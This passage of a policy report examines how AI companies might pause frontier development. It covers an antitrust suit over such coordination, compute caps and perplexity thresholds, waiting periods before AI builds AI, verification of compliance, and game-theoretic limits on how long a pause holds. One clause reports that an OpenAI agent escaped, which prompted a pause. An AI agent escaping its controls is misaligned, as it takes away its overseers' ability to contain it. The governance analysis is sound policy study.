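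The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies said about antitrust law. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue this shows the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

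The statements are good evidence that the companies talked and that their leaders liked the idea of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they agreed to do so. Amodei and Altman committed their companies to embedded evaluators, not to delaying any training run. In the cinema case, the distributors received the same letter and also changed their terms in the same way. The subscribers would similarly have to show that the AI companies changed what they did because of the alleged agreement. OpenAI did pause later in September, but after one of its own agents escaped, which could explain the pause.

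The subscribers say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Suppose it made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less a month to each of ten million people for six months. They would lose $60 million, and the companies would owe them three times that, or $180 million. To prove the loss, the subscribers would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement.

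The plaintiffs object to companies restraining themselves collectively, which they call a "shortcut", instead of each taking responsibility for its own products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that a company can slow down by itself for safety reasons and that companies can ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

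SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported 16 November). That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

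### Is safety a defence?

If a court found an agreement, the companies would probably argue that it made AI safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap work that could endanger the public.

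The Court held that under the rule of reason, courts judge a restraint by its effect on competition, so rivals can't defend one by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It didn't decide whether the society was right about the danger. An exception for dangerous goods and services, it wrote, would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", and anyone who wanted one would have to persuade Congress. In 2021 the Court took the same approach to college sports, rejecting the argument that the organisation that runs them should be exempt because of its social aims.

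CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the AI subscribers making much the same argument, that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". A joint halt to all large training runs would be hard to distinguish from the engineers' rule, since its whole purpose would be to stop rivals from racing.

A narrower agreement would have a better chance of being lawful. The engineers' rule applied to every project, however safe, and directly prevented price competition. Under the Alaga and Schuett scheme, developers would pause only models like the one that failed, and could still compete on price and sell their other products. They could also argue that common safety tests improve competition, because customers can't judge a model's dangers themselves and so can't reward the safer company. That argument supports publishing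 test results, which inform customers, better than it supports a joint halt, which leaves them fewer models to choose from.

### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

Amodei wanted the American government to mediate between AI companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman welcomed consistent federal safety rules, but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

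Amodei and Altman disagree less than they seem to. A company probably doesn't need a waiver to reassure others by letting in evaluators or publishing test results. Amodei also wants companies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which is much riskier, and Altman doesn't explain in his reply how they could do that lawfully.

Antitrust officials have mostly supported Altman's side. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate cooperation on safety doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any AI company with a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But as Mondaq points out, that statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination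 on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the other main antitrust agency, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks they want to protect themselves from new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

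Amodei's waiver would cover only conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A collective pause needs the broad exemption because a waiver that covers only conversations wouldn't allow companies to agree to stop.

### What existing law offers

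Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about waivers suggests. For example, they can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The department is also considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

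A review letter would be useful for a programme of shared tests, but it wouldn't stop subscribers from suing. A waiver an agency issued on its own authority wouldn't stop them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had jointly bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices, even though they claimed that federal officials had known and approved. Companies that coordinate with the White House's encouragement therefore can't count on immunity unless Congress has provided for it.

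The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Companies that notify the government of a joint project owe only single damages if they lose an antitrust case, and the court has to consider the project's benefits. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it would suit a joint safety laboratory better than a pause.

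Companies could also work through a standard-setting body, which would publish common tests and the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. Courts tend to accept such standards if they rest on technical grounds and the process is open to more than a few large companies. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several developers founded in 2023, could make pausing after a failed test a condition of membership. Such a condition would go well beyond an ordinary standard, and a court might treat it as an agreement among the members to pause.

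The Defense Production Act may come closest to the waiver that Amodei asked for. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic in 2020. But it has mostly used the Act to increase supply, so opponents would probably challenge using it to stop production.

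### The European exemption

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts any that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. It must also restrict competition no more than necessary, and it can't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The companies must prove that their agreement meets all four conditions.

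In 2000, the European Commission announced that it had used this exemption to approve an agreement among manufacturers of most of Europe's washing machines to stop making and importing the least efficient models. Buyers lost some cheap models but would save on electricity. The Commission also gave some weight to Pigou's third party by counting the benefit to everyone else from less pollution.

An AI pause might qualify by the same reasoning. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines, in a chapter on sustainability agreements, allow companies to eliminate competition temporarily if this doesn't affect competition afterwards. But AI companies would also have to show that their own customers gained enough to make up for the wait, and that a milder measure wouldn't work. Even if they succeeded, the EU exemption wouldn't protect them from a lawsuit in California.

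### An exemption or a duty?

American companies that want to agree to a pause would be safest if Congress exempted such agreements from antitrust law. Congress might require officials to attend the meetings and companies to publish the terms, and it could let the exemption expire after a few years. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance in Washington even to a limited waiver for joint safety standards. Even with an exemption, companies could still decline to join a pause.

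Congress could instead require every frontier developer to pause under the same conditions. The companies wouldn't need an exemption, and the careless ones would have to stop too. But the law would have to specify which training runs it covers, and too broad a definition could stop researchers whose work puts nobody at risk.

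## Can large training runs be limited while researchers stay free to choose their work?

The simplest restriction would cover only the largest training runs, using a compute cap, which is an upper limit on the compute that any one run may use. Few organisations can afford a run near the frontier, so a high enough cap would affect almost no one who studies AI. Researchers could work on any idea they liked and publish the results, as long as no run exceeded the cap. Most of them would give up little, since even researchers at the leading companies can't start a large run without first getting the chips.

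### How a compute cap would work

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide "pause button" for training. One of its eight authors belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. Governments would first agree on a ceiling on training compute, measured in FLOP. Sellers would record every advanced chip and check who was buying it, and export controls and production quotas would limit how many chips reached the market.

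The chips could also enforce the ceiling. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence. Or it might exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips, so nobody could join several small clusters into a large one. Inspectors would check the records afterwards. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this arrangement to income tax, which employers withhold from wages before auditors look for evasion. They acknowledge some of the hardware isn't ready.

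They prefer a compute limit to tests of dangerous abilities because testers can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They note that regulatory proposals often mention 10²⁵ FLOP for a single run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

### Who would fall under a cap?

In 2025, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. On their fairly optimistic assumptions about how efficiently the chips work, a developer that wanted to reach a given limit in 90 days would need roughly this many:

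| Cap on one run | H100 chips needed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | $4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | $41 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | $410 million |

Renting the chips for three months would cost much less than buying them, so a well-funded start-up could afford a training run that reached a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, though most university departments could not. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level. A cap meant to affect only a handful of leading developers would have to be at least ten times higher.

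### How better methods weaken the cap

Algorithmic progress raises what a capped run can achieve. If C is the cap and better methods multiply the value of each operation by g every year, then after t years a run at the cap is worth

C × gᵗ

in today's terms. With a threefold yearly gain, a capped run is worth nine times its compute after two years. With a sixfold gain, it is worth 36 times. A developer that kept to a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP could then train a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

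The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That range implies a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times in one year and 3 to 28 times in two. A sixfold yearly gain is slightly above the range. But the paper's data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they miss most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

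Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues found that the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, and that methods for small models have improved much more slowly than people assumed. If so, a low cap would remain effective for longer than the threefold figure implies.

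### Does this progress need large experiments?

Better training methods weaken a cap on large runs, but the cap would also slow the search for those methods if researchers could only find them through very large runs. A talk posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, lists expensive experiments as one possible bottleneck, though not a decisive one. The speaker guesses that better software of all kinds, from training methods to prompting, produced about half of AI progress over five years. If that is right, freezing the compute of the largest runs would roughly halve the pace of AI progress, provided software kept improving at the same rate.

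Training methods would probably keep improving for some time under a cap on the size of each run, because the cap doesn't limit how many runs a company does. With 100,000 H100s, a company could do a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, or about 3,000 such runs a year. It would only need methods that work at the size of the cap, and it could test them at that size. It would also have a stronger reason to look for better methods, since it couldn't get a better model by using more compute.

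A government could instead limit the total compute that a company spends on improving its models. That would slow the search for better methods, but managers would have to refuse many more of their researchers' experiments.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep the per-run cap and lower it as methods improve. A panel of experts would meet regularly and revise the limit whenever a model reached a given level of ability with less compute than before. They cite the European Union's AI law, which already lets the European Commission change its compute threshold without a full vote in parliament. But a falling cap affects more people every year. If it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, this is how many H100s could break it in 90 days:

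| Years after the start | If methods improve threefold a year | If methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 144 | 36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |

After four years, a rule that began with large companies would apply to university laboratories, or even to anyone who owned one powerful chip.

### The November 2025 proposal

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that a lasting limit on training would also require limits on research. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades. It sets these limits:

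| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

This cap is much lower than most people have in mind. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could repeat either run, although people could keep using both models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. The rule for existing models would stop a developer from improving today's best system with a lot of reinforcement learning.

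Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after about four years an unmonitored cluster of that size could match in nine days the result of a run that takes 10²⁴ FLOP with current methods.

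Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary here. If methods kept improving threefold every year, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. They doubt anyone could monitor all those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about another sudden advance like the transformer, which inspectors might not foresee, and about entirely different kinds of AI that need far less compute.

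The agreement would forbid research that brings superintelligence closer and research that makes violations harder to detect. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" suggests how broad the first category could be. It includes network designs, training algorithms, ways of choosing or generating data, and ways of dividing the work among chips, but not prompting or other techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged. The second category would presumably include research on training over slow connections. Inspectors could limit chips to such connections, which with today's methods are good enough to run a model but not to train one, and this research would defeat that safeguard.

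### Would the restriction be narrow?

Scher and colleagues expect most research to remain unrestricted. They would make explicit exceptions for AI with a particular application, such as driving, and they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons before. Scher and colleagues expect "negligible collateral damage" outside AI, though they accept that the restriction might have to be "somewhat broad" within the field.

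Limits on large training runs seem to leave researchers outside AI largely free to choose their work. A chemist would have to manage without better general models, but could still study any chemical question and use the models that already exist.

"Somewhat broad" understates how much AI research would be affected, because network designs and training algorithms are central subjects in machine learning. A better way to train a self-driving car may also be a better way to train a language model. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on machine translation. An official applying the proposed exceptions that year could easily have approved their project as a useful application, and so allowed the kind of advance that the agreement is supposed to prevent. To stop the next such advance, officials would have to forbid a lot of harmless work.

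The restriction could also grow. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could broaden it immediately for 30 days if waiting would pose a security risk, and the United States and China could then approve the change for longer. Scher and colleagues say it might eventually have to cover other kinds of AI. More people might also need to be watched if AI systems let amateurs do work that now takes years of training. The weapons precedents are of limited help here because a bomb designer eventually needs uranium or plutonium, while a machine learning researcher can test many ideas on one computer.

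Scher and colleagues are probably right that a fixed cap couldn't hold for decades while researchers kept improving their methods. But they can't both catch the next transformer and leave most of machine learning alone. (Whether it would be wrong to stop those researchers is a separate question.)

### A waiting period before AI helps to build AI

Another approach is to limit what companies do with a finished model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, full recursive self-improvement could make it harder for people to keep control of AI. The company says its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But METR found that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year before, which suggests that writing code was only one of several things holding researchers back.

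If AI could do all of its own research, software progress might speed up tenfold, according to *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*. A method that improved threefold a year would then improve about 59,000-fold (3¹⁰) in a year, and a regulator who revised a cap once a year could not keep up. The speaker thinks bottlenecks might prevent this, but doesn't rely on them.

The law Amodei wants would apply the 60- to 90-day wait only to a significantly more powerful model. UA.News reports that a government agency could make the wait much longer and that the law would include narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic may also lengthen its own 14-day wait. Amodei argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

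A fixed waiting period matters more as development gets faster. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 14-day wait adds only about 8% to the time. If AI cut the work to two weeks, the same wait would double the time, and a 75-day wait would make it more than six times as long. If each generation needed help from the one before, Amodei's law would allow at most four to six generations a year, while Anthropic's rule would allow up to 26.

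People might disagree about whether four new model generations a year is slow enough, but Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, has no doubt that the 26 allowed by Anthropic's rule is too many. He compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. If dangerous capabilities are still six generations away once self-improvement takes off, which Häggström considers an optimistic assumption, Anthropic's rule would delay them by 84 days in total, and Amodei's law by 12 to 18 months.

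The rule also has gaps. During the wait, a company can keep using its previous model, which may be almost as good. It could also release many small improvements, none of which clearly "advances the frontier". And somebody has to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, although the same experiment can do both. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic currently makes that distinction for itself.

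A waiting period burdens researchers very little. They can study whatever they like, at any scale, and only have to do without their newest AI assistant for a while.

### Limits on capability

According to UA.News, Amodei considered limiting the compute that companies use to increase capabilities, but he prefers his own proposal, capability thresholds that a regulator would choose. OpenAI also wants thresholds, but has itself suggested a way to measure them.

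OpenAI's main measure would be perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, made the case for it in a November post (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He reports its logarithm, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI calculates it on a fixed sample of its own code that the models haven't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The scores below are from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and the third column converts them into a typical probability (a geometric average):

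| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right fragment | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Major results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go below an agreed score until they can understand and monitor their models better. For example, they might first need a replacement for today's method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects important new abilities in the next range of scores but can't say which ones. He also thinks AI could help produce a rush of better pretraining methods as early as 2027.

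A perplexity limit has one large advantage over a compute limit. Better pretraining methods let developers train a more capable model within the same compute limit, but they lower the model's perplexity, which brings it closer to a perplexity limit. Developers can also track perplexity during pretraining and stop at the limit, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities require a model that is already somewhat capable.

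The main weakness of a limit based on perplexity is that perplexity hardly reflects anything that happens after pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model is far more capable. Nearly all the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of the progress of the next two and a half years.

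Pachocki concedes this, along with several other problems that Mint's *Explained* lists. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable even in principle. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only about a sixth. Regulators who spaced their thresholds evenly could therefore be allowing much larger steps than they realised.

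Companies split text into fragments differently, which can even reverse a comparison between models. One model might average 0.9 on a passage split into 100 fragments, for a total of 90, while another averages 1.1 on the same passage split into 80, for a total of 88. The second model predicts the passage better despite its worse average. Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes would solve this. Companies can also share a test. Thezvi writes that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's code and reported a score of 0.819.

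Perplexity could work as one of several measures, and OpenAI proposes to combine it with other evaluations. But OpenAI hasn't said which ones, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no date for a first limit. Anthropic would rather test capabilities directly, but thezvi complains that it hasn't named a specific measure.

### Which design leaves the most freedom, and which the least risk?

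This ranking assumes that everyone complies and that the limits stay in place for several years. It is a judgment, since nobody has tried any of these designs except the 14-day wait.

| Design | Choice left to researchers (1 = most) | Risk left (1 = least) |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 1 | 6 |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 | 5 |
| Capability thresholds | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed cap of 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 | 4 |
| Cap that falls as methods improve | 5 | 2 |
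| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with research limits | 6 | 1 |

Limits that leave less risk usually also leave researchers less choice. Capability thresholds are the exception, because they leave less risk and more choice than a fixed cap. Developers could do very large runs if they had good enough safeguards, and couldn't get round the limit by using a more efficient method. But this depends on tests that can detect a dangerous model. Without them, thresholds would probably leave more risk than a fixed cap.

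The ranking of these designs also depends on how long the limits last. If training efficiency triples every year, a capped run six months from now will match a run that uses only 1.7 times as much compute today. If efficiency grows sixfold, the multiple is 2.4. A government could allow for that by setting the cap a little lower at the start. Regulators can also measure compute now, while companies are still discussing what a capability threshold should be. For a pause of six months or a year, a fixed cap is therefore the best of these designs, and it wouldn't require anyone to give up a line of research. Over ten years, however, even a threefold yearly gain would raise the multiple to about 59,000.

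## How long could a pause hold, and how would it end?

In an assurance game, doubt alone can end a pause, because each side would restart if it thought its rival already had. Checks therefore reassure honest participants as well as exposing dishonest ones. They also have to work quickly, because a government that learns of a secret training programme only after its rival has overtaken it can do little about it.

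### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check on each other. They start with chips, because training needs large numbers of them and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory fairly easily, but existing chips would be harder to track because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record.

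| What to check | Method | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | A register of owners and locations, and inspectors who count | Within a year |
| Data centres | Satellite images of construction | Within a year |
| Movement of chips | Jointly monitored fences, gates and cameras | Within about two years |
| A chip's location, without a visit | Timing its replies to servers around the world | Two to four years |
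| Declared runs | Repeating part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust | After both sides have built and accepted one |
| Power use | Comparing readings with those from approved work | Uncertain, and inspectors would first need to see the code |
| Staff reports | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Already common in other fields |

Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. Operators could log each chip's work so that inspectors could rerun a sample in a shared data centre and compare the results. But the code would be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, and each side would have to trust that the data centre didn't leak it. Allowing only slow connections between small groups of chips avoids this problem, because inspectors can check the cables instead of the code. Engineers could also seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor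 that monitors it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

They conclude that most of their methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. A pause that began soon would therefore depend on governments letting a rival's inspectors into their data centres. A pause that also covered research would be harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, and warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), inspectors would also have to monitor the use of any dangerous models that already existed when the pause began.

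### A clock that runs while everyone complies

Hardware that accumulates during a pause makes the restart more dangerous and also weakens the pause while it lasts. The economist Li Gan shows this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), using a model of two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips, so their compute doubles every six months. The follower's capability stays fixed during the pause while its compute grows, so the later it secretly resumes, the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen frontier.

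In Gan's model, the follower's progress each month is

own research + δ × (gap between follower and leader)

The first term grows with the follower's compute. The second represents ideas spreading from the leader, which close a share δ of the gap each month, about 10.6%. As the gap narrows there is less left to copy, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both countries first honoured the pause for a year, the follower would then need 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7.

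Gan then asks whether the two countries would still want the agreement. He gives each country these payoffs, in arbitrary units:

- C = 2.5 if both keep the pause
- T = 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time
- R = 1 if both race

Monitoring detects a secret effort at an average rate of m times a month and costs each country η × m, with η set at 27. The other country has w months in which a response would still help, where w is the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting.

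A cheat that escapes detection gets T, and one that doesn't ends up in a race and gets R. The chance of escaping is e^(−mw), so keeping the pause pays at least as well as cheating if

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w

But each country would rather race than spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, so m can't exceed (C − R)/η. Both conditions hold only if

w ≥ [η/(C − R)] × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

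The time available to respond to cheating must be long enough to keep the cost of adequate monitoring at or below the value of the pause. With Gan's numbers, that minimum is 18 × 0.383, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below it in month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but neither would pay for the monitoring required.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is worth its monitoring |
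|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never worth it |

Equal safety research helps a pause hold because it makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by breaking it. A stronger follower makes a pause harder to hold because it relies less on copying. If it had the leader's compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start.

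### Plan A and its five-year pause

In July 2026, the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under this plan, called Plan A, the United States and China would make an agreement in 2029, raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, stop at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume five years later. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the project, explains that the two countries would control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both could audit. The project estimates that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

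Gan says that Plan A, like any such agreement, has to pass his test, but he doesn't run a five-year case. In his closest example, a six-year pause that assumes AI improves more slowly, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring in month 19.1. Extending the equation from his main example, with the same inputs, gives a catch-up time of little more than one month by the end of the fifth year, but the countries would need 6.9 months. On these numbers, Plan A fails the test by a wide margin unless monitoring becomes far cheaper or something keeps the catch-up time from shrinking.

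Plan A also differs from Gan's example in ways that make the test harder. His pause begins when AI can automate programming, while Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top experts, where he assumes that the same compute produces research ten times as fast. Two countries that had raised a shared ceiling would also probably enter the pause nearly equal, so whichever one cheated would immediately be ahead. Gan finds that a pause between equals can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. In his model, the pause lasts until month 12.4 if cheating is worthwhile only with a 12-month lead, but it never starts if a six-month lead is enough.

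### How much weight can 19 months bear?

The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than the date. The time to respond shrinks as long as a potential cheater's compute keeps growing. The date depends on payoffs that he says are not guided by evidence, and on a lag and catch-up time that he takes from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

How long a pause could hold also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The game puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40%, but Gan's simulation of AI development puts it at 80%. At 80%, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer waiting to racing, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. Safety research eventually lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable, and the pause then works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28% risk, the pause has less benefit and lasts until month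 0.1.

Gan's standard of deterrence is also low. It requires only that monitoring make cheating unprofitable on average, and at the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that does so catches only 32% of secret efforts in time. A government worried about its own survival would want better odds, but even the most monitoring that either country would pay for catches only about 49%.

Another assumption has the opposite effect. Gan treats the follower overtaking the leader's paused capabilities as decisive, even if it is temporary. In his simulation, however, a leader that pauses for the full three years still reaches top-expert AI first, even if the follower cheats from the first day. If reaching top-expert AI first is what matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

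### Four endings

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a pause should end, assuming that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute. He surveys treaties on weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, none of which specifies an achievement that would end the treaty. They mostly set out how a country can leave.

| Ending | Who decides | Incentive for the parties |
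|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The negotiators at the start, and the members if they vote on an extension | Prepare for the restart, and lobby before the vote |
| Safety condition | An expert body, or governments on its advice | Do safety work, but aim it at the wording of the condition |
| Gradual rise | The members together, one step at a time | Stay for the next rise, and press for it early |
| Collapse | Any member that leaves or cheats | Be ready to restart before the others |

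Pauses with a fixed end date have many precedents, and in Gan's model a short one also limits what cheating can gain. A follower that cheated from the first day of a one-year pause would only just catch up when the leader restarted on schedule, and one that began later wouldn't catch up. A pause of up to a year therefore needs much less monitoring than a long one. Renewing the pause removes this protection, because a secret effort can continue into the next term.

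Finke grades safety conditions for ending a pause highest on tracking the real danger, but they are hard to write. In one test he describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based on the first test would have ended the pause too early. If an expert council decides instead, it could be stricter or laxer than the governments that appointed it, and governments may not join if the council can overrule them. If every government has to approve, one that is behind in AI could refuse in order to hold the leader back.

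If the limit rises gradually, companies gain something by staying in the agreement, and they restart in small steps instead of one large jump. A secret programme also takes longer to catch up with a frontier that keeps moving. In Gan's model, a leader that spends just under 1% of its compute on improving capabilities, instead of the usual 50%, never loses its lead to a follower going at full speed, though the lead can shrink to almost nothing. The drawback of a gradual rise is that each increase needs a new negotiation.

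A pause can also collapse because one member leaves. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals before that treaty expired. The right to leave makes it easier to join, but it also lets a member demand concessions by threatening to leave, and gives every member a reason to prepare for resuming the activity, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. Finke would require four months' notice. He bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

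He recommends a pause of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. This favours the member that most wants to restart, since it only has to block both the conditions and the extension. If the pause continued by default, it would favour the most cautious member, and countries that feared a permanent ban might refuse to sign.

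Finke's proposal also assumes, optimistically, that governments fear AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and that they will comply mainly to protect their reputations. He grades the different endings by his own judgment and gives no calculation for the five years. If Gan is even roughly right, the members would stop paying for adequate monitoring long before the organisation had to finish its work.

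### What could stop the clock or speed it up?

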